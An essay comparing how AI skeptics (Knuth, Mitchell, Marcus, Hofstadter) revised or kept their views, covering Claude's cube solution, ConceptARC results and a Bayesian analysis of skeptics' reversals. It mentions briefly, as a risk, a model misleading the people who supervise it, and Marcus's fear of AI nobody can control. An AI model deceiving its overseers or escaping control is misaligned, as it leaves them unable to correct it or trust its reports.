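When *m* = 3 there are 27 points, from 000 to 222, and 81 arrows. From 022, for example, the arrows lead to 122, 002 and 020. The three routes must leave each point by different arrows, and there are six ways to arrange this. That makes 6²⁷ possible arrangements for the whole cube, or about a billion trillion. Nearly all fail because some route returns to its start too early. Knuth later counted 4,554 splits that work.

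Mathematicians had known since 1982 that *m* = 2 is impossible. Knuth had solved *m* = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every size from 4 to 16. A general method therefore very likely existed, but neither of them had found one.

### Thirty-one explorations

Stappers then gave the problem, in Knuth's exact words, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. Claude could write and run programs, and Stappers told it to record the result of each attempt in a file before starting the next.

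Claude first tried simple formulas, but none worked. It then tried a brute-force search for *m* = 3, which was too slow, and a snaking path that solves the two-dimensional version of the problem. A three-dimensional version of that path gave one good route, but Claude couldn't split the remaining arrows into two more.

On the fifteenth attempt, Claude had the useful idea of sorting the points into slices by the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every arrow raises this sum by 1 and so leads from one slice to the next, and the problem becomes choosing what to do within each slice. Search programs built on this idea soon found solutions for particular sizes but no pattern that covered them all, and after attempt 25 Claude concluded in its log, "Need pure math."

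Attempt 27 nearly succeeded. Its three routes were each a Hamiltonian cycle for every size tested, but they clashed at a few points, and Claude showed at attempt 29 that no repair of that kind could work. Claude then went back to a solution its search had found ten attempts earlier and noticed that the choice in each slice depended on only one coordinate. At attempt 31, about an hour after the start, it turned this observation into a short program that gave correct routes for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers checked every odd size up to 101.

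Stappers decided to ask Claude and told it to keep records. He had to restart it when it stopped on random errors, which lost some of the earlier results, and he had to keep reminding it to update the file. Claude came up with the slicing and the final pattern, and Knuth doesn't mention any mathematical hint from Stappers for the odd sizes.

### Knuth's proof

Checking sizes up to 101 doesn't prove that the method works for 103, and Knuth supplied the proof himself. Claude's rule for the first of the three routes uses *s*, the remainder that defines the slices:

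- If *s* = 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*.
- If *s* is between 0 and *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*.
- If *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.

For *m* = 3, a route starts at 022 and runs through 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020 and 021, which completes the nine points with *i* = 0. It then moves to 121, covers the nine points with *i* = 1, then the nine with *i* = 2, and returns to 022.

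Knuth showed that the same thing happens for every odd *m*. The first coordinate changes only when *s* = 0 and *j* = *m* − 1, so the route stays in one layer of the cube until then, and he had to show that it covers the whole layer before leaving. In the layer *i* = 0, *k* goes up by 2 each time the route returns to the slice *s* = 0. Going around a ring in steps of 2 reaches every position if the number of positions is odd. With five positions, the order is 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. With six, it is 0, 2, 4 and then 0 again, so this argument fails for even sizes. He dealt with the other layers and the other two routes in similar ways.

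Knuth also worked out that exactly 760 solutions of the same general type work for all odd sizes, including the one Claude found. He looked at several others and didn't think any were nicer. By 4 March, Kim Morrison had translated Knuth's proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### The even sizes

Claude had found separate solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8 along the way, but it got stuck when Stappers asked it to continue with the even sizes in general. In the end it could no longer write and run its test programs properly, which Stappers found "very weird". He tried again for about four hours on 2 March, this time giving technical advice by suggesting a particular piece of search software. Claude made some progress but did not find a general construction.

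Other people solved the even sizes with other models. On 4 March, Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, sent him a program by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex that handles even sizes from 8 upward. Ho had tested it on every even size up to 200 and on some as large as 2,000, where the cube has 8 billion points. The pattern was much more complex than the one for odd sizes, and Ho expected a proof by hand to be far messier. Ho then asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro for a proof and got a 14-page paper. Ho did not edit it, and Knuth called it "apparently flawless". Soon afterward, Keston Aquino-Michaels used GPT and Claude together to find a much simpler construction for the even sizes.

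All of this was in the version of the note that Knuth dated 6 March, a week after the first. He had proved the odd case himself, but a model had now written the proof for the even case.

### "What a joy it is"

Knuth's note opens with "Shock! Shock!" and stays cheerful throughout. He wrote, "I'll have to revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days." He said it was a joy to learn that his conjecture had a nice solution and to celebrate a dramatic advance in "automatic deduction and creative problem solving". The line about his opinions appears in an excerpt that the programmer Simon Willison posted on 3 March, so Knuth based it on the odd case alone, before anyone had a construction for the even sizes.

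He didn't explain which opinions he meant or what would replace them, and "one of these days" sounds like a joke about being in no hurry. The best guide to his old opinions is the 2023 letter, in which he described ChatGPT as having a "surface-only understanding of buzzwords" and imagined a world of machines that are "0.01% intelligent (say)". He has changed his mind since then, but far less than Hofstadter did.

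Knuth's later comments in 2026 point the same way. In *Recent News* on his website, Knuth (2026) files *Claude's Cycles* under the heading that AI had "greatly surprised" him "for the first time". (He still puts "AI" in quotation marks.) In May he reported three more surprises. Among them, GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and Tomas Rokicki, had improved on results in a mathematical note he wrote in 2020, and a reader had used Claude to find a serious bug in a program he had put online in about 2001.

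Knuth gave his annual Christmas lecture on 3 December under the title "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". The abstract, in Stanford's *Donald Knuth’s Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new tools as unthinkable five years ago, unreliable a year ago and now "amazingly helpful". This suggests that he changed his mind because the tools improved, and that his low opinion of them in 2023 may have been correct when he formed it.

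The same tools had by then caused him a practical problem. For decades, Knuth has paid readers $2.56 for each error they find in his books. In November, Knuth (2026) announced in *Moratorium* that he would stop looking at new reports for the time being, because language models had made his readers so productive that he could not keep up. Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, a short news report on the lecture, reports that he described single emails with more than 200 errors and days with as many as 300 reports. Knuth adds in his notice that the vast majority of recent reports repeat errors that others have already sent in. He blames nobody and apologizes for having made the errors.

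### A checked answer and a fluent one

Hofstadter changed his mind because chatbots had begun to give sensible answers to almost anything, which he took as a sign of thought. Much the same fluency impressed Knuth in 2023 but did not change his opinion much. He revised it later because of one answer that he could check completely.

Anyone with a computer can check whether Claude's three routes through a cube visit every point, and the result doesn't depend on how intelligent Claude sounds. Fluent answers are much harder to judge, as Knuth had found when the reply that read best, about *The Haj*, turned out to be almost totally wrong. He also knew how hard the cube problem was, since he had failed to solve it himself. Claude is unlikely to have copied the solution, because nobody seems to have had one. Aquino-Michaels found a related 2025 paper that Knuth had missed, but it doesn't solve the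 problem.

The evidence is narrow, however. Patient trial and error suits computers, and someone could compare the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which was also beyond dispute but showed little about intelligence in general. The comparison is only partly fair, because Deep Blue was built for chess and won by searching, whereas Claude wasn't designed for this kind of puzzle and had to notice a pattern in what its search had found. But the same model then failed on the even sizes, so its success on one question didn't guarantee success on another, even a closely related one.

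Hofstadter feared that machines would outdo people at nearly everything. His evidence was a general impression, which was relevant to that fear but hard to verify. Knuth's evidence was a single theorem, which was easy to verify but too narrow to establish so broad a claim. Later results cover much more of mathematics. In November 2026, for example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Claude passed a full computer check. Someone who thinks as Knuth did in March now has far more evidence, and doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot understands what it writes.

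### No claim about risk

Knuth revised a claim about what AI can do but not his other claims. He described Claude as putting on "a new thinking cap" and saying things to itself, but he did not argue that it was conscious, and he may only have been telling the story vividly. He didn't mention extinction, loss of control or the eclipse of humanity. His example shows that a person can be shocked by what a machine does without becoming more afraid of it.

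Knuth probably reacted differently from Hofstadter largely because he had different things at stake. Hofstadter had tied human dignity to the depth of the mind, so he saw a machine's success as a loss for people. Knuth wanted to know whether his conjecture was true, and Claude's answer gave him a theorem to prove and better material for his book.

However, his calm is weak evidence that AI is safe. He never said it was, and he ended *Claude's Cycles* by remarking that he was much more qualified to write other stories than stories about language models. He also asked readers not to write to him about the subject.

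Knuth had used stronger language about danger in 2023, when he thought much less of the technology. In his letter to Wolfram, he mentioned a news story about ChatGPT inventing a sexual harassment accusation against a real law professor, and asked how anyone trains an AI to tell "such convincing lies". He also praised a magazine column by Gary Marcus for brilliantly describing the "terrifying consequences of these developments".

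## Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus: the same models, the doubts kept

Marcus, whose column Knuth had praised, shared Knuth's low opinion of the 2023 chatbots and has hardly changed his mind since. Mitchell has kept her doubts too, and neither believes that language models think as people do. Mitchell has mostly tried to measure the difference, while Marcus has campaigned about the harm that unreliable machines could do.

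### Why Hofstadter's fear did not persuade Mitchell

Mitchell got her subject from Hofstadter. For her doctorate she wrote Copycat, a program that finds analogies between strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*. The same question about *xyz* is harder because nothing comes after *z*. Copycat sometimes found the elegant answer *wyz*, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of the start.

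When Hofstadter told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified, Mitchell knew what he thought was at stake. But she didn't share the premise behind his fear, that a machine matching a human achievement shows how little that achievement required. Hofstadter himself had resisted that inference after Deep Blue, and Mitchell continued to resist it after later AI successes. In her 2019 book, she concluded that people overestimate progress in AI and underestimate the complexity of their own intelligence, and that superintelligence was still far off.

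This position can become too comfortable, since anyone can respond to any success by supposing that the machine did it some other way. Mitchell's version is better because she tries to find out how the machine did it.

### Exams the model may have seen

OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a list of excellent exam scores. About two weeks later, in an interview in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*, Mitchell explained why the scores impressed her less than they impressed others. Each year's new exam questions resemble the old ones, so a model's training data may include very similar ones. She had tested this on the earlier ChatGPT. A Wharton business school professor had given it an MBA exam question and rated the answer A+. Mitchell kept the problem but changed the story around it, and got a poor answer.

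She also argued that an exam measures ability only if certain assumptions about the test-taker hold, for instance that they have not memorized all of Wikipedia. Her host, Jim Rutt, had given the chatbot a vocabulary test that serves as a rough measure of IQ, and it got 38 of 45 questions right, for a score of 119. Among people, a large vocabulary tends to go with general intelligence. Mitchell doubted that this correlation would hold for language models, which pick up a large vocabulary from their training whatever else they can do, but she called this an empirical question. She complained that outsiders could not settle such questions for GPT-4 because OpenAI had not given them proper access to the model or said exactly what was in the exams.

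One reworded question, put to the weaker model, is slim evidence, and Mitchell readily agreed that GPT-4 was doing much better. Her point about correlations holds up better, but it also applies to failures. If human tests don't measure machines properly, a mistake that would show a person to be incompetent may show much less about a model.

### Sixteen simple concepts

Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute wanted a test that a model could not pass by remembering text. They started from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this type, the rule is to delete the top and bottom objects.

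Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, thought Chollet's puzzles were often too hard, and that solving one did not prove that the solver had grasped the idea behind it. They picked 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test grids. For sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape in one puzzle, keep only the lines that run in the same direction in another, and decide whether two halves of a grid match in a third. A solver who understands sameness should be able to solve all three.

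The researchers recruited 482 people online. They dropped 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers and 12 who failed very easy check puzzles. The remaining 415 had three guesses per grid and solved 91% on average. GPT-4 received the same grids as rows of numbers, one for each color. It also had three guesses and solved 19% or 25%, depending on a setting that controls how random its answers are.

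*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) repeated the test that November with fuller instructions and a worked example, because the original instructions were very brief. GPT-4's score rose to 33%. Its results ranged from about 60% on one of the "top and bottom" groups to 13% on extracting objects, while people scored at least 83% on every concept. Some critics had also thought it unfair that people saw pictures and the model saw numbers, so the researchers gave the 48 easiest puzzles as pictures to a version of GPT-4 that could read images. It solved about a quarter of them, compared with 69% for the text version and 95% for people.

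They concluded that GPT-4 could not robustly form abstractions. A better prompt had just raised its score noticeably, but the gap is too wide for poor prompting to explain all of it. Still, the score doesn't measure only understanding. In the first test, a program that searches through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations solved 52% of the tasks, and nobody would say it understands more than GPT-4.

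These results appeared in the same year that Hofstadter told Brooks that AI was now finding the essence of situations all the time. The results and his claim could both have been right, because situations like sour grapes are common in text, and a model that handles familiar resemblances well may still handle unfamiliar ones badly.

### The same puzzles, better models

In 2023 language models typically solved 10 to 12% of Chollet's original puzzles. By the end of 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had reached 88% on a comparable set. Mitchell's group then went back to its own 480 puzzles to test o3 and two rivals, this time counting only the first guess (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). The human volunteers from 2023, rescored in the same way,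 got 73%.

| Solver | Form of the puzzle | Guesses | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | pictures | 3 | 91% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | numbers | 3 | 33% |
| People | pictures | 1 | 73% |
| o3 | numbers | 1 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | numbers | 1 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | numbers | 1 | 60% |
| o3 | pictures | 1 | 6% |
| o3, able to run Python code | pictures | 1 | 29% |

The researchers also asked each model to state the rule it had found. In one puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the colors happened to be numbered. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule of this sort or an incorrect one, compared with about 7% for people.

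That comparison is uncertain, because about 19% of the rules that people gave for their correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. In the unlikely case that all of those answers relied on shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. People might also have used more shortcuts if they had seen rows of numbers, but nobody has tested this.

Some of the study's results favor the models. Most of o3's correct answers to the number puzzles used the intended idea, so it solved roughly half of all the puzzles in the way the designers wanted. GPT-4 had solved a third by any method, with three times as many guesses. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%, so it sometimes found the rule but still got the answer wrong. Beger and colleagues conclude that scores can underrate a model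 as well as overrate it.

A critic could accuse Mitchell, with some justice, of raising her standard, because her group counted any correct grid as a success in 2023 and asked about the rules only once a model had caught up with people. But the question wasn't new. Before GPT-4 existed, the group had already looked for shortcuts in programs that beat people on an earlier kind of puzzle. The large gap in scores that the group found in 2023 has since closed for puzzles in number form. The finding that models often solve these puzzles differently from people has held up better, though the group has not published the same test on the much stronger models of 2026.

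Researchers have had a similar argument about the letter-string puzzles that Hofstadter invented. One group found that GPT-3 solved them about as well as people. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tried variations, such as a shuffled alphabet, which lowered the models' scores but hardly affected people's. The first group replied that GPT-4 could solve these too if it was allowed to run code, and that it had struggled with counting positions in the alphabet.

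### Mitchell in 2026

In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell told Riley (2026) that the speed of AI's rise had surprised her. She does not count herself among the "die-hard AI haters" and finds the field a wonderful way to study intelligence. She still thinks that making sense of new situations takes something like a model of the world and a large measure of analogy, and that language models don't yet have that capacity. She is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body.

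Mitchell's worries are closer to Dennett's than to Hofstadter's. She mentions Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote Eliza and then spent years warning that people would trust such programs too much, give up control to them and let the programs think for them. She says these are all current concerns, and that the old fear of military uses has returned. She is frustrated that famous people call AI systems sentient, devious or scheming, and that politicians make policy on that basis.

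She is right that such words suggest motives nobody has demonstrated. But rejecting the word "scheming" doesn't settle how dangerous the behavior is. If a model misleads the people who supervise it, they are in trouble whatever is happening inside it.

In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduced Mitchell as arguing that AI is an "alien intelligence" and that researchers should study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. The interview also brings up Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 a psychologist showed that Hans could answer only when it could see a questioner who knew the answer, because it was reacting to tiny movements the questioner made unintentionally.

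### Marcus and the better ladder

Marcus has criticized neural networks since the early 1990s. For his doctorate, he studied children who say "goed" instead of "went". Some neural network researchers thought a child could make this mistake just by generalizing from examples, without having a rule for the past tense, but Marcus argued that the child was applying a rule.

He later found a simple demonstration of what worried him. A small network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. When it is then given an odd number, it copies the other digits but still puts a 0 at the end, because every number in its training ended that way. A person realizes at once that the job is to copy the number, whatever it is. Marcus thinks the mind can do this because it works with variables, as algebra does, and that a good AI system would combine neural networks with that sort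 of symbol manipulation. In 2012 he wrote in the *New Yorker* that deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, was a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon." He was still using that line in his talks in 2023.

### The wall

Marcus's best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in Nautilus in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. OpenAI researchers had found that language models improve steadily as they get bigger and are trained on more data. Marcus objected that these "scaling laws" measured word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they were only observed trends that might stop. He pointed to research in which bigger models had stopped improving much on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice.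 GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it, followed by the sentence "You are now dead."

The text is more cautious than the title, saying that "we may already be running into scaling limits", perhaps close to the point of diminishing returns. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities. Nobody can yet refute that version. But a reader in 2022 would have expected the models' reasoning to stall, and it improved enormously. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, a defense of moderate skepticism, Williams (2026) says that responsible skeptics should avoid confident forecasts that deep learning will soon hit a wall.

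Marcus can partly defend his position, because companies did not get these gains just by making the networks bigger. They trained models to work through problems in steps, and gave them calculators, programming languages and proof checkers, which all manipulate symbols. The results are hybrids of a kind, which he had called for, but they are not quite what he described. A network that learned from data, the part he distrusted, writes the code and controls when it runs.

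Multiplication shows the difference. In October 2023, *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discussed a network that still got many long multiplications wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus thought that no amount of data would make such models truly understand multiplication, and he rejected partial credit, since 47,323 × 19,223 is exactly 909,690,029. A model that can run code now gets such products right every time, provided it sets up the calculation correctly.

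He has also made forecasts that are easier to score. In mid-2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI would still be unable to do in 2029. His list included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form a computer can check. The kitchen forecast looks fairly safe for now, but the one about proofs already looks wrong, since models in 2026 write long computer-checkable proofs of their own.

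### Mediocre AI

When Marcus signed the pause letter in March 2023, some readers assumed that GPT-4 had changed his mind. He replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that his beliefs were the same and that he still thought language models had little to do with AGI. He was worried about "mediocre AI", unreliable systems that companies deploy widely and connect to everything.

Marcus argued that the damage something can do depends more on power and access than on intelligence. In principle, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Language models had done little harm as laboratory curiosities, but now criminals knew about them, and one company had just raised $350 million to let the models operate any software. Europol, the European police agency, had warned that month that language models would help with fraud, propaganda and terrorism. Marcus thought propaganda and terrorism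 aided by them could conceivably lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of a disease.

Much of the danger comes from scale. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only once in a million conversations, but people have a billion conversations with it every day, it gives dangerous advice a thousand times a day. For some uses, customers abandon a product that keeps making mistakes. A swindler has no reason to, because a million fraudulent messages are worth sending even if only a handful work.

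This argument puts Marcus in agreement with people he had opposed for years. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he wrote that he and Hinton had come to agree that AI posed serious risks in both the near and the distant future, though they still disagreed about the technology. On 16 May 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing, where both men asked for regulation. In 2025, The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* reported that he was still convinced generative AI was too flawed to transform the world, while Altman had dropped his calls for caution.

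Marcus's most specific fear, about the 2024 American election, did not come true. Researchers who studied the election afterward found many AI fakes but little sign that the fakes had affected the result. His broader prediction, that companies would connect unreliable systems to nearly everything before anyone had good control over them, was much more accurate.

### From 1% to 3%

In March 2023 Marcus mentioned a 1% chance of catastrophe in a tweet, but explained the same week that this was "just a thought experiment" and that nobody knew the real number, except that it wasn't zero. By June he told Taipei Times (2023) that he was not very concerned about extinction, at least for now, because the scenarios were not concrete enough. In May 2025 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, and Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025) presents the question as whether the chance of catastrophe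 is about 50% or below 1%. Marcus took the low side, arguing that people are too varied, too spread out and too resourceful for AI to kill them all.

Two months later Marcus raised his estimate to "maybe 3%". In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he attributed the change to the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to AI causing a catastrophe.) Grok had been producing antisemitic abuse, and xAI evidently could not stop it. At the launch, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Marcus feared what might happen if one reckless person had a global platform, a fleet of robots and an AI that nobody could control.

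Marcus wrote that Grok 4 was a long way from AGI and hardly able to plan world domination. He raised his estimate because of how people were behaving, which is consistent with what he had said in 2023. The estimate is rough. He did not calculate it, and he thought there was almost no chance that Musk would have a billion robots within the decade, although robots were part of the scenario. He also began by discussing literal extinction and ended with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is far more likely than extinction.

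In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned on television that humanity might not exist in five years. In *Two dire warnings*, Marcus (2026) thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would soon do, but found his account of how people in the leading laboratories think plausible and disturbing. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told viewers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and complained that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" distracted from harms AI was already causing.

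### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics has been the hardest test of both skeptics' doubts. Fortune (2026) reports that AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and that one of OpenAI's models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, followed in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

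Mitchell's objection about training data can't explain these results, because nobody had a proof that the models could have been trained on. The comparison with Clever Hans is also weak here, because the psychologist exposed the horse by having people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, and an open problem is that kind of question. A computer then checked every step, so accepting the answer didn't depend on anyone's impression of it.

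In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) said that a large batch of results from OpenAI in October might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of the proof checker Lean. He said outsiders could not tell which, since OpenAI had not disclosed its method or how often it failed. Mitchell made much the same complaint about GPT-4's exams, and Marcus's is just as reasonable, because a hundred successes in a hundred attempts mean something different from a hundred in a million.

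Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) he argued that it did not show that AGI had arrived. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided Claude for months. The proof also relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory, a feat of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

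Two months earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician with rival work on Navier–Stokes, had publicly called OpenAI's proof "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Scientific American took this to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence, so either side can cite the same chess match.

Marcus gives Lean too much credit, because it can tell a mathematician whether a proof is correct but doesn't find the proof. The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair here, as it was for Knuth's cube, because Claude is not a single-purpose machine. The point about human guidance is fair for the Riemann hypothesis but weaker for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI set thousands of AI agents to work, although Buckmaster disputes where they got their method. Marcus's best point is that mathematics lets a machine check its own work, which makes it easy to practice and to search for answers. Success in mathematics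 is therefore weaker evidence of how well machines will do in fields where nobody can say for certain whether an answer is right.

The failed forecasts were therefore mostly about what the models would be able to do: that reasoning would soon stop improving, that the gap on abstraction puzzles would stay wide, and that machines would not be turning proofs into code by 2029. Someone who trusted Marcus or Mitchell on those questions in 2023 would have underestimated the models of 2026.

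Several of their objections never depended on those forecasts. Mitchell can still ask whether a score means the same thing for a machine as for a person, and a model that proves theorems may fail at things any mathematician finds easy. It is also still unclear whether anything in the model understands the proof. Marcus's argument about risk largely holds despite his errors about capability. He said that danger comes from access and poor control, and people give more access to a system that works.

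## How much a skeptic's reversal should move someone else

In the summer of 2023 David Brooks called himself an AI "limitationist". He thought AI would be very good at tutoring children and summarizing meetings but would not replace people. In his view it had no understanding, self-awareness or emotions, and was bad at reasoning about causes. In *Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed*, his column about Hofstadter, he says he had recently come across Hofstadter's 2018 essay on Google Translate and had been happy to find a scientist he admired on his side. Then he read in an AI newsletter headline that Hofstadter had changed his mind.

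Brooks listened to the podcast, phoned Hofstadter and came away shaken. He usually discounted such talk from technology executives, who he thought knew machines better than minds, but he couldn't say that of Hofstadter. But he wrote that Hofstadter had not fully converted him. He still saw the systems as tools, though he believed this "a lot less fervently than I did last week".

GPT-4 had not changed during that week. In *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, Woodard (2025) asks why such news should move anyone, since another person's change of mind adds nothing directly to the evidence on the question. Woodard answers that it can still be a sign that the other person judges the available reasons better than we do, that the question deserves another look, or that there is evidence we haven't seen. Brooks immediately took another look by picking up the phone. How far his opinion should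 then have moved can partly be calculated.

### Bayes' rule in odds

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

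The probabilities below are illustrative, because nobody knows how often skeptics change their minds when human-level AI is near or how often they do when it isn't.

Suppose a reader in 2023 thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI is near, say within ten years. If it is near, the reader thinks a particular skeptic has a 30% chance of publicly reversing, because the machines will be improving in ways an attentive person can notice. If it isn't, the reader puts the chance at 10%, because people also change their minds for bad reasons. The likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3, so a reversal raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability from 10% to 25%.

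If the skeptic doesn't reverse, the ratio is 70/90, or about 0.78, and the probability falls to about 8%. The fall is small because a reversal was unlikely either way, but it can't be zero. Beforehand, the reader sees a 12% chance of a reversal and an 88% chance of none, and the probabilities that would follow from each, weighted by those chances, average to the original 10%. So anyone who would worry more after a reversal has to worry slightly less each time a skeptic looks at the same machines and keeps their doubts.

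Mitchell and Marcus had refused to change their minds by the time Brooks wrote. A reader who treats them and Hofstadter as independent, and counts one reversal and two refusals, gets a ratio of about 1.8 and a probability of 17%. But a skeptic's silence counts only if the skeptic had a chance to speak. Hubert Dreyfus died in 2017, before GPT-4 was released, so his silence about it isn't evidence.

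The starting point matters too. The same ratio of 3 takes someone from 1% to 3%, or from 50% to 75%. Williams gives the fact that crazy things rarely happen as a general reason to start low on the most dramatic predictions about AI. But a starting point should also reflect everything a person already knows. Williams notes that by November 2026, the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete half the time was doubling every three to four months. A reader who knows this should start well above 10%, and needs Hofstadter's opinion of GPT-4 much less.

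### From human-level AI to catastrophe

The headline that startled Brooks said Hofstadter had changed his mind on "Deep Learning & A.I. Risk", which makes two subjects sound like one. Suppose a catastrophe requires human-level AI and has a 10% chance of happening if such AI is near. If Hofstadter's reversal raises someone's probability that such AI is near from 10% to 25%, their estimate of the risk rises from 1% to 2.5%.

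The whole increase comes from the first step. Hofstadter's reversal is not evidence about the chance of catastrophe given such AI, and he gave no argument about it. A reader who hears how frightened he is may still raise that chance too, perhaps from 10% to 20%. The reader's estimate of the risk would then double to 5% only because of how frightened he sounded.

The assumption that catastrophe requires human-level AI is also open to dispute. Dennett and Marcus worried about machines well below that level. Someone who accepts their arguments should already have been worried, and news about Hofstadter's timeline would do little to change their estimate of the risk from such machines.

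### Which skeptics people hear about

News coverage creates a selection effect, because it makes skeptics who change their minds much easier to hear about than those who don't.

Suppose a reader who follows no particular skeptic learns only that at least one of 20 independent skeptics has reversed. If human-level AI is near and each skeptic has a 30% chance of reversing, the chance of at least one reversal is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%. If it isn't near and each has a 10% chance, the chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Because at least one reversal is likely either way, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.14, which raises the reader's probability that human-level AI is near from 10% to about 11%.

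The ratio falls steadily as the group grows:

| Skeptics who might have made the news | Likelihood ratio of "at least one reversed" | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 11% |

Brooks's case belongs somewhere in the upper half of the table. He had picked out Hofstadter before he saw the headline, which favors the first row. But a headline about Steven Pinker or Noam Chomsky might have startled him just as much, and he would then have written a column about that. If five people's reversals could have had this effect on him, 18% is the better figure.

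A full count of skeptics would be far more informative than any single story. Among 20 skeptics, we would expect about six reversals if human-level AI is near and two if it isn't. Four or more reversals would raise the probability that it is near, while three would lower it to about 4%. Someone who read three true, alarming stories about converts would therefore have good reason to become less worried if the other seventeen skeptics had looked at the same machines and disagreed. A proper count would require a list of skeptics made before ChatGPT came out. Hofstadter, Dennett, Knuth, Mitchell and Marcus can't substitute for that list, because they were selected for their fame and the contrast between their reactions.

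A count of reversals should also include people who moved the other way. Woodard retells an ancient story in which somebody asked the skeptic Arcesilaus why pupils left every other school for Epicurus but never left Epicurus for another school. He replied that a man may become a eunuch, but a eunuch never becomes a man. His joke explains why pupils moved in only one direction without conceding that Epicurus was right. With AI, it is hard even to know whether people are moving in only one direction, since an enthusiast who gradually loses interest is unlikely to announce it.

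### Advice from a biased adviser

The case for giving a reversal extra weight depends on who is speaking. If a well-known enthusiast has a 95% chance of saying that human-level AI is near when it is, and an 85% chance of saying so when it isn't, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. It raises the reader's estimate from 10% to 11%, whereas the skeptic's reversal raised it to 25%. If the enthusiast announced doubts instead, the estimate would fall from 10% to about 4%.

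Political scientists have studied this as a problem about advisers. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Randall Calvert modeled a rational decision maker who has to use imperfect advice, and found that in some reasonable circumstances they should listen selectively to sources that share their own leaning, though this usually looks closed-minded. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. If a general who nearly always favors force advises against an invasion, the president learns something a neutral adviser could not have conveyed.

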